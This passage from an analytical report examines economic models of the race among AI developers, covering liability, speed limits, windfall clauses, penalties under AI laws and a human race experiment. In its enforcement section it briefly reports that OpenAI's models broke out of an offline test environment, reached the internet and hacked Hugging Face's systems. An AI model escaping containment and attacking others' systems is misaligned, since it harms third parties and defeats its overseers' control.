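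Tan would require a deposit before deployment so that the leader can pay. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if nothing went wrong. In his equations, by contrast, the leader pays only if its AGI is unsafe. Losing $80 billion for certain deters a firm as much as a 20 percent chance of losing $400 billion, so the proposed rule would need only a fifth of the deposit that the equations imply. The rule would be more like a fine for skipping certification than liability for harm, and its usefulness would depend on whether the certifiers could recognise unsafe AI.

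Tan's main caveat is that liability does not remove the winner-takes-all prize. A player that would lose all its power by coming second may decide that winning is worth forfeiting the deposit. He therefore recommends combining liability with a rule that shares the prize.

### What the cancellation needs

As in the earlier example of two firms racing to build AGI, the danger cancels out only if a player expects its rival to go ahead. If the rival will wait, the player should deploy only when its own expected payoff is positive. The threshold then rises from $25 billion to $75 billion and now depends on D. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that rivals accelerate by default, whereas in models where high risk restrains firms, they can respond to each other's restraint.

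Both players' AGI must also be equally safe. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it fears a catastrophe from the rival's AGI more than one from its own. In the example, this removes the threshold, so the player would deploy however little AGI was worth. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". Several heads of AI companies have justified competing on similar grounds. If a player instead thinks its rival's AGI is safer, the danger gives it a reason to wait.

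The loss must also be the same for both players. A leader that would lose more than its rival, perhaps because customers would abandon it, has some reason to be careful even without a new law.

Tan also compares the two payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. His result therefore explains why fear of a shared disaster might fail to stop a player that is about to lose. It doesn't rule out that danger affects players earlier in a race, when they can still agree to slow down or do more safety research.

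A small disaster would therefore not slow the race by itself. It might convince everyone that D was larger, but D has no effect on the decision. It could help by leading governments to impose liability or share the prize. Weil's proposal likewise needs small disasters, because they give courts something to punish.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that charging firms for the harm they cause still leaves some of the pressure to be first. In its model, two firms improve their AI systems over time, and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Without a rule, they release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), while the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the public harm delays release only to 0.78, but this recovers 54 percent of the lost welfare because the first improvements in safety matter most. Qi would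 add a minimum safety standard to close the rest of the gap. Because the draft is preliminary and the numbers are illustrative, it supports the general point better than it supports any particular tax.

### Penalties compared with a three-month lead

Most penalties in current AI laws are far too small to produce the effects in these models. They also apply to breaches of duty rather than to harm itself. But they can still affect a developer's speed in some cases, because a developer that promised three months of tests and skipped them could owe a fine.

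The value of a three-month lead depends on how much it increases sales. If a company has annual sales of $20 billion and being first raises them by 10 percent for three months, the lead brings in an extra $500 million. This estimate is probably too low overall because, although it leaves out the cost of serving the extra customers, it also leaves out customers who stay after the three months and any lasting advantage in the race.

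The last two columns of the table show how large the increase in sales must be to match each maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Company earning $1bn a year | Company earning $20bn a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 12% | 12% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.02% to 0.06% |
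| Illinois' SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.02% to 0.06% |

A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of the $500 million the larger company gains from the lead, so it would take 167 such fines to outweigh the gain. Illinois can also fine developers $1,000 a day for some failures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but a full year of these fines would total $365,000.

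The European fine is much more serious because it grows with the company. The maximum fine of $600 million would exceed the $500 million gain, but a company that put its chance of receiving that fine below 83 percent would still expect to profit from the violation. In Gan's model, a lead is worth far more, because a three-month head start raises a lab's expected payoff by about 8 percent, and that payoff includes everything the lab stands to gain from the most advanced AI.

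The chance of being fined also depends on who can bring a case. Latham & Watkins note that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue. An attorney general who is busy or sympathetic to developers could leave a violation unpunished.

### Enforcement so far

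Nobody has had much chance to enforce these penalties yet. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleging that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control over its AI.

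The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

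Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. The newspaper describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims come from laws that apply to other industries too, so a developer's legal risk isn't limited to the small fines in the new AI laws.

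The case resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, because OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". But the models did the damage during testing, so a charge that applied only to released models would not have covered it. The allegations are also unproven, and the cost of this kind of haste won't be known until there is a judgment or settlement.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not pay a fine to keep working at the same speed.

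## When a change in payoffs turns racing into restraint

In the first section's table, a charge of 1 on racing left both firms racing, while a charge of 3 made both take care. In richer models too, a cost or danger can grow for some time without changing what firms do, and then pass a point where racing stops being an equilibrium or restraint becomes one. This is the main theoretical objection to the strong form of the claim, because it means firms may stop racing while still seeking profit. The dispute is then about where that point lies and whether a rule can reach it.

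### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the exact points at which a change in payoffs turns racing into restraint. As the first section described, two firms race or pace while a safety threshold rises. A firm can move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1, so a racing firm eventually passes it. The hazard is the yearly rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. It is zero until the leading firm passes the threshold.

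A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

A year of racing raises a firm's profit at the rate α, and a year of racing by its rival lowers that profit at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profit at 15 percent a year. (These figures are invented.) If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, which means moving at the same speed as the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, each firm is then worth the following multiple of its current yearly profit:

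both race: 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard)

both pace: 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium | Longest wait the firms accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 1.7 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing | 3.9 years |

With a hazard of 2 percent, the firms cannot sustain a shared pace. The worst a rival can do to a firm that breaks away is to race as well, and the firm is then worth 14.3, more than the 10 it is worth if both keep to the shared pace.

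With a hazard of 7 percent, the same threat deters a firm from breaking away, because doing so provokes a race that leaves the firm worth 8.3, less than if it had kept pacing. But racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens would lose its lead by slowing down and would be safe only until the rival caught up.

With a hazard of 12 percent, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The leader sets the level of danger, so by staying at the threshold it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. It gives up half of its 20 percent growth, or 10 percentage points, which is less than the 12 percent hazard it avoids. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

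In general, permanent pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and unrestrained racing stops being an equilibrium when it passes (1 − g)α. These boundaries are 5 and 10 percent in the example. (If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

As the middle row shows, a rule could make restraint possible and still change nothing if each firm still expects the other to race. The firms would also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a public agreement.

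If the firms are already above the threshold, a pause stops their growth, but their existing systems remain dangerous. At a hazard of 12 percent, two level firms in the pacing equilibrium wait for safety to catch up only if this takes less than 3.9 years (last column), and otherwise they race. Even a large danger may therefore fail to restrain AI companies whose systems are already far ahead of safety research.

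### What a regulator could shift

Fudenberg and Koh don't include a regulator, but their formulas show what a regulator could change. Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the example fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 3 percent, where previously only racing was possible.

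This is consistent with Gan's finding that better safety research makes labs speed up, because firms that pace also go faster when safety advances faster. They follow the threshold without running ahead of it. However, if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

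Patience also helps when the greatest danger comes late in a race, because a patient firm gives that danger more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't move the boundaries.

A 30 percent tax on all profit would multiply every value in the table by 0.7 and leave the boundaries where they were, just as a profit tax leaves effort unchanged in the basic contest. A charge that firms pay only while they are above the safety threshold would lower the value of racing but not of pacing. At a hazard of 2 percent, a charge of 40 percent of profit would lower the value of racing from 14.3 to 8.6. Pacing would still be worth 10, so the threat of a race could now keep the firms pacing, although the danger had not changed.

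That charge follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, though it isn't in their paper, and it is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. To work, it would have to exceed 30 percent of profit, and the regulator would need to know where the safety threshold was. Liability could have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

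### Hidden progress

The threat of a race deters a firm from speeding up only if its rival would notice. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which rivals see a firm's capability only after a delay. A firm can then race unseen for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close if both race.

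In the example with a 7 percent hazard, pacing holds with any delay of up to 4.7 years. At a hazard of 5.2 percent, just above the lower boundary, it holds only with delays of up to about five months. These limits are long because profits in the example respond slowly to capability. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, at less than six months and about two weeks respectively. Below the lower boundary, pacing fails however short the delay is. Once the hazard reaches the upper boundary, pacing can hold with any delay, although racing is then also an equilibrium in this version.

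A disclosure rule could therefore make restraint possible even if it cost firms very little, and an estimate of compliance costs would not capture that effect. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to track unreleased systems, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. The quarterly summaries that New York will require go to the state, so they would help make restraint possible only if rivals could learn something from them.

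### A dilemma or a coordination problem

Simpler models with only two choices produce a similar threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, models two countries that can develop AGI at normal or accelerated speed. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

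A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the country's rival is already accelerating, the country incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, so it gains the full (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the first part of the formula is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

| Shared cost c | Gain from accelerating if the rival holds back | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | Is mutual restraint an equilibrium? |
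| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 24 | No |
| 40 | −16 | 24 | Yes |
| 400 | −376 | 24 | Yes |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The other rows are what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which each side does better by doing what the other does. The game changes when c passes 24. This threshold is much lower than the full first-mover advantage of 80 because accelerating only improves a country's chance of winning that advantage. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes.

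The report also lets the countries earn money while they wait for AGI. Each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. A country then earns C if both hold back and F if it accelerates alone. If each country commits to one speed, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the top row, if p is 0.9, the left side is 14/9, or about 1.6. If C and F start out equal, a charge of slightly more than 1.6 per round on accelerated development would make restraint stable. This is small compared with the first-mover advantage of 80, but a country that accelerated could expect to pay it for nine rounds, or about 14 in total. Small regular charges can therefore add up to a deterrent, provided that AGI is some way off and the government collects them before it arrives.

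*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, expresses the threshold as a probability of doom. Suppose that winning is worth W, doom costs D and nothing changes if both sides pause. If the chance of doom is q, building AGI alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). The post gives an example in which doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so restraint becomes an equilibrium once q passes 10 percent. If doom is as bad as winning is good, q must pass 50 percent.

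A reader of the post objects that someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might place enormous value on winning. The objection is fair because the threshold depends on how much the people in charge value winning, so two companies facing the same danger could be playing different games.

Other work on competition between countries also treats restraint as possible. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it could rely on the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time to a model of the race, and these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

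### Opposite answers from similar models

The third column of the last table shows why a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone in some models. In Tan's model, the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares its options (see the previous section), just as c does here when a rival is already accelerating. Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that holds back, and c then matters a great deal.

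*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts Tan's AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country can expect to survive if neither side strikes first, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Waiting doesn't offer that protection in the AGI race, because the rival's system could cause the same catastrophe.

The results therefore depend partly on whether one firm's restraint makes everyone safer. Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, but they suggest relaxing this assumption. Suppose that one accelerating country causes harm of c and two cause harm of 1.5c. A country then gains 24 − 0.5c by joining a rival that is already accelerating. That is a gain of 4 when c is 40 but a loss of 6 when c is 60, so at 60 the country holds back whatever its rival does. A large enough danger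 can then rule out racing altogether, as it does at the top of Fudenberg and Koh's range.

For a change in payoffs to produce restraint, rivals must also be able to respond to each other's choices. In Tan's model, a player chooses when it deploys, and the first deployment ends the game, so its rival can't respond. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race, pause and start again, so each has time to punish the other for speeding up. A firm that slows down can also speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

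Real AI development probably resembles each model at a different stage. Companies release many AI systems before one could decide the race, and they can see and respond to what their rivals release. They can also withdraw an ordinary product. In the final stage, deploying a system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, or that its owner can't control, would be much harder to reverse. Rules that change payoffs therefore seem more likely to produce restraint before that stage than during it.

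The prospect of a final sprint could still weaken restraint earlier on. Abraham and colleagues note that if players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they defect in every round. They know nobody will cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn them cooperation later, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can survive if nobody knows which round will be the last and the players care enough about the future. So uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may help restrain the race.

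### Punishing haste and rewarding care

In all of these models, firms or countries choose their best response to a rival. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) instead simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whatever earns the most. In its simulations, punishing unsafe developers can slow them down, but can also suppress useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers speeds up development while keeping it safe in several scenarios.

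A simplified race shows how this can happen. Suppose that two developers compete for a prize of 100 and start a new race as soon as one ends. Safe development takes a year. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, but an unsafe winner loses the prize with probability p. Two developers that finish together share the prize, so their average yearly earnings are as follows:

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
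| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

If p is below 33 percent, two unsafe developers each earn more than two safe ones, because 75 × (1 − p) is above 50. A punishment that forced both to be safe would then make them worse off. With p at 20 percent, for example, each would earn 50 instead of 60.

When p is above 33 percent, safety is better for the pair but may not be better for each developer. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects a payoff of 25 from safety and 112.5 × (1 − p) from haste, so it prefers haste until p reaches 78 percent. Punishment is useful between 33 and 78 percent because developers may prefer haste even though it leaves both worse off. Above 78 percent, they have good reason to be safe without punishment.

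Now suppose that a reward, such as free computing power, makes safe developers 1.6 times as fast as before. With p at 20 percent, two safe developers each earn 80 without taking a risk. They would each earn 50 without the reward, or 60 if both were unsafe. A safe developer also beats an unsafe one to the prize, so with the reward, developers don't have to choose between safety and innovation.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the reward and any harm to the public. If unsafe development harms the public too, society should prefer safety even when p is well below 33 percent, and a punishment that looks excessive to the developers may be justified. The reward also speeds up development, which doesn't help if the danger comes from speed itself.

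### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company competing with one other participant.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

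Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The losing player ran no risk, and a setback didn't hurt the rival.

The table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards. Its last two columns show what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe. A player who also chose Safe every time would earn 59.

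| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected points from one Unsafe choice | Expected points from nine Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 99 | 12 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

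This is weaker evidence than it first seems that changing a firm's costs does little to stop it racing. The last two columns show that the design still gave a player who cared only about money a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once. A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a Safe rival, and even at the highest maximum it carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback in a nine-round race. The higher maximum made choosing Unsafe constantly a bad choice, but it hardly changed the marginal gain from choosing it occasionally.

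People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it is weak evidence that risk changed their behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how the other groups had behaved. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

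The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after a round in which only the rival had chosen Unsafe as after one in which both had chosen Safe. This fits models in which firms match each other's speed. It doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the player's, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

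The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was only just significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, the players for whom the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again was slightly higher were those further ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

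Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the haste came from competition. Testing that would require some participants to develop alone or compete for a smaller prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two competing companies, but its players are language models, which follow more extreme policies than people do.

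Firms differ from these participants in ways that could make them more or less careful. A company has staff who can calculate the value of a delay, and it would notice a large change in its expected losses more reliably than someone playing a short online game for a few pounds. It also has investors, a reputation and contact with its rivals, which the experiment left out. And a setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, so the results are weak evidence of whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would deter AI companies. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a rule can greatly increase the penalty for constant haste and still leave a small lead worth taking.

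## Rules that shrink the prize or limit every firm's speed

In the race experiment, a small lead was worth taking even with a heavy penalty, because the winner still received 100 points. A government could make the lead worth less or cap every firm's speed. A cap depends much more on enforcement than a smaller prize does, because firms would still be rewarded for breaking it.

### Sharing the winnings

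*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The share they give away rises with the company's profit as a proportion of the world's annual economic output.

| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
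| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, or about 10 percent of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI, not to slow the race. Two of their design goals even work against slowing it, because they want signatories always to gain by earning more and to stay competitive with companies that don't sign. In the basic contest, effort is proportional to the prize, so taking 10 percent of the prize would lower effort by only 10 percent, and a clause meant to restrain racing would have to take far more.

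Companies might agree to give away a larger share of a windfall while it still looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that their clause would have an expected cost of $649 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of a windfall, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The clause can still affect speed, because the gain from speed also depends on the windfall happening. If hurrying raises the chance of a $5 trillion profit by a tenth of a percentage point, the clause reduces the expected gain from hurrying from $5 billion to $4.5 billion.

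*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which teams give up safety to win. Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and losing to the rival is as bad for a firm as a disaster. The rival will cut its safety to zero to win, so the leader can win only if its own safety level is no higher than 0.4. The table shows what happens if the winner must donate half its profit. A payoff of 1 is the value of winning with a safe AI and keeping all the profit.

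| Rule | Value to each firm of $1 donated | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | – | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half donated | $0 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half donated | $0.80 | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Half donated | $1 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the clause halves the prize but changes nothing else. The only downside of haste in this model is the risk of losing the prize in a disaster, so halving the prize halves both the gain from haste and the downside. In the basic contest, firms instead pay for effort themselves, so a smaller prize justifies less of it. The clause works in the lower rows because the losing firm also values the donations, which makes losing better than a disaster. It therefore works only if the donations go to causes that every competitor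 cares about.

Both firms do better in the lower rows than without the clause, so they have an incentive to sign. Bova and colleagues find that this incentive is strongest when the competition is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause should bind only once every competitor has joined, and find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Enforcement could be harder after a firm has won, because a company with transformative AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting.

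They concede that a tax might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only companies' consent and can send money across borders. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that windfall clauses, liability and verification all need an authority that can force the players to comply, and no such global authority exists.

### How much sharing is enough

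*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates what share of AGI's value the second player to deploy would have to receive to stop players from deploying AGI at an expected loss. In the earlier example of Tan's game, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs $20 billion and a catastrophe costs each player $200 billion.

| Second player's share | AGI value above which a player would rather deploy first ($bn) | AGI value at which deploying first breaks even ($bn) |
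| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25 | 75 |
| 20% | 42 | 94 |
| 40% | 125 | 125 |
| 50% | Never | 150 |

At a share of 40 percent, players no longer deploy at a loss, and both thresholds equal the $125 billion at which they would deploy if they decided together. In general, the necessary share is

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the probability that AGI is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. Here that is 40/(20 + 80), or 40 percent. A larger D raises the share, but never above half. Liability, by comparison, had to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global.

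Too much sharing can hold back an AGI that is worth deploying. Suppose the AGI is worth $200 billion and the players split its value equally. The player that deploys it can expect $20 billion and the other $40 billion, because only the first pays the $20 billion deployment cost. Each would therefore rather wait for the other to deploy. Tan considers it safer to share too much than too little, since the gains lost to delay are finite and recoverable. That argument is persuasive if the alternative is global ruin, but less so when patients die before an AI system finds a treatment.

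Sharing also reduces the reward for useful research. In the basic contest, taking 40 percent of the prize cuts all effort by 40 percent, whether it goes toward a better medicine or a slightly earlier release. O'Keefe and colleagues' lowest bracket limits this effect, because a company in their 2060 example would owe nothing on its first $268 billion of yearly profit. But investors who value AI companies mainly for the small chance of a windfall would still pay less for them.

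### One limit for every lab

Gan's common rule limits speed directly by setting the share of computing power that every lab may use for capability research. In his main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get through the dangerous period, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The best rule for the labs as a group sets the share at 0.06 percent, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 percent. If the rule may delay the labs by no more than a year, the best share is 7.7 percent, the period lasts 30 months, and the probability is 47 percent.

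One lab that adopts a limit alone achieves much less.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research share if only one lab adopts it | Catastrophe probability if one lab adopts it | Catastrophe probability if all three do | Part of the common rule's risk reduction that one lab achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

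One lab accounts for a third of the danger, so in the top row it can remove only a third as much cumulative hazard as the common rule would. If its rivals kept their research share at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 61 percent, because the remaining danger would probably still be enough to destroy everyone's business. The rivals slow down somewhat, which lowers the probability to 57 percent. Gan notes that this response depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

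### Why firms would still cheat

The common rule does not change what a lab gains by arriving first. In Gan's scenario, one more month of head start adds 2.75 percent to a lab's expected payoff. At the 0.06 percent limit, the extra danger from that month lowers the payoff by only about 0.08 percent. In the unregulated race, labs speed up until another month of lead isn't worth the added danger. The rule holds them far below that speed, so the incentive to go slightly faster is greatest when every lab is obeying it.

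Cheating could also be hard to detect. Under Gan's formulas, a lab that used 0.5 percent of its computing power for capability research instead of 0.06 percent would finish about 18 months before its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to about 65 percent. Inspectors would have to notice that the lab had diverted less than half a percent of its computing power while the rest served customers or did safety research. A looser limit would be easier to check but would remove less of the danger.

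The inspectors also need to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides verifying a limit on computing power into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the agreement, tracking new chips so that they enter monitored facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. Initial declarations would cover most existing chips, but an owner with enough undeclared chips could still break the limit. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

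If the government enforces the limit with fines, the size of the fine matters as much as the size of a charge on racing. In the first section's example, a firm gains 2 by racing, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be more than 4 to deter it. A speed limit therefore also changes the payoffs of any firm that can break it. A regulator that can shut down a data centre has a stronger tool, because it can stop the cheating before the firm collects the prize.

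A common rule does have one advantage over a fine on a single firm. Players in the race experiment were much more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival alone had done so. If AI companies behave similarly, catching the first violation could prevent several others.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings as soon as it made them, the gain from speed would disappear without any limit on speed. The labs would all work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together, so research couldn't put any of them ahead and there would be no contest.

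The hazard externality also disappears. If one of three labs does a little more research, it raises the industry's average by a third of that amount. Compared with every lab doing the same, this brings the industry's arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third as much danger. The lab therefore weighs benefits and dangers in the same proportion as the labs would if they decided together. Average research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, as it does under the common rule. If only the contest were removed and each lab kept its findings private, average research would be 0.33 percent.

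Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this:

- A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With a delay of three months, its odds against each rival would be about 25 percent better.
- Labs can keep some of their research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too.

The second problem makes publication almost as hard to enforce as a speed limit. A lab that hid one important discovery while reading everyone else's would have a lead that nobody else could see. Regulators would have to look for secret knowledge, which leaves less physical evidence than a secret data centre. Publication could also give dangerous capabilities to people outside the race, a risk that Gan's calculation doesn't include.

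### The example of drug approval

A regulator can also let firms develop products as fast as they like but block the sale of unsafe ones. Most countries regulate medicines this way, requiring a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Suppose a drug is worth $1 billion to its maker if regulators approve it, and each month of earlier sales is worth another $40 million. (These figures are invented.) Skipping three months of trials would raise the value of an approved drug to $1.12 billion but lower the chance of approval from 90 to 60 percent. That would cut the drug's expected value from $900 million to $672 million, so the company completes the trials. The need for approval therefore removes the gain from skipping safety work, but the company would still pay up to $36 million (90 percent of $40 million) to finish the same trials a month sooner, perhaps by recruiting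 patients at more hospitals.

This depends on how well the regulator can recognise a poorly tested drug. If skipping the trials lowered the chance of approval only to 85 percent, the company would skip them, because it could still expect $952 million.

Drug companies do race for regulatory approval. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, found that most competitors to the first drug in a recently created class were already in clinical trials when regulators approved that first drug. This timing looks more like a race than later imitation.

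Regulators can also face pressure to move fast. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since the 1990s. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis, and the pattern alone doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. But it is a reason to be careful about promising AI companies a decision by a fixed date.

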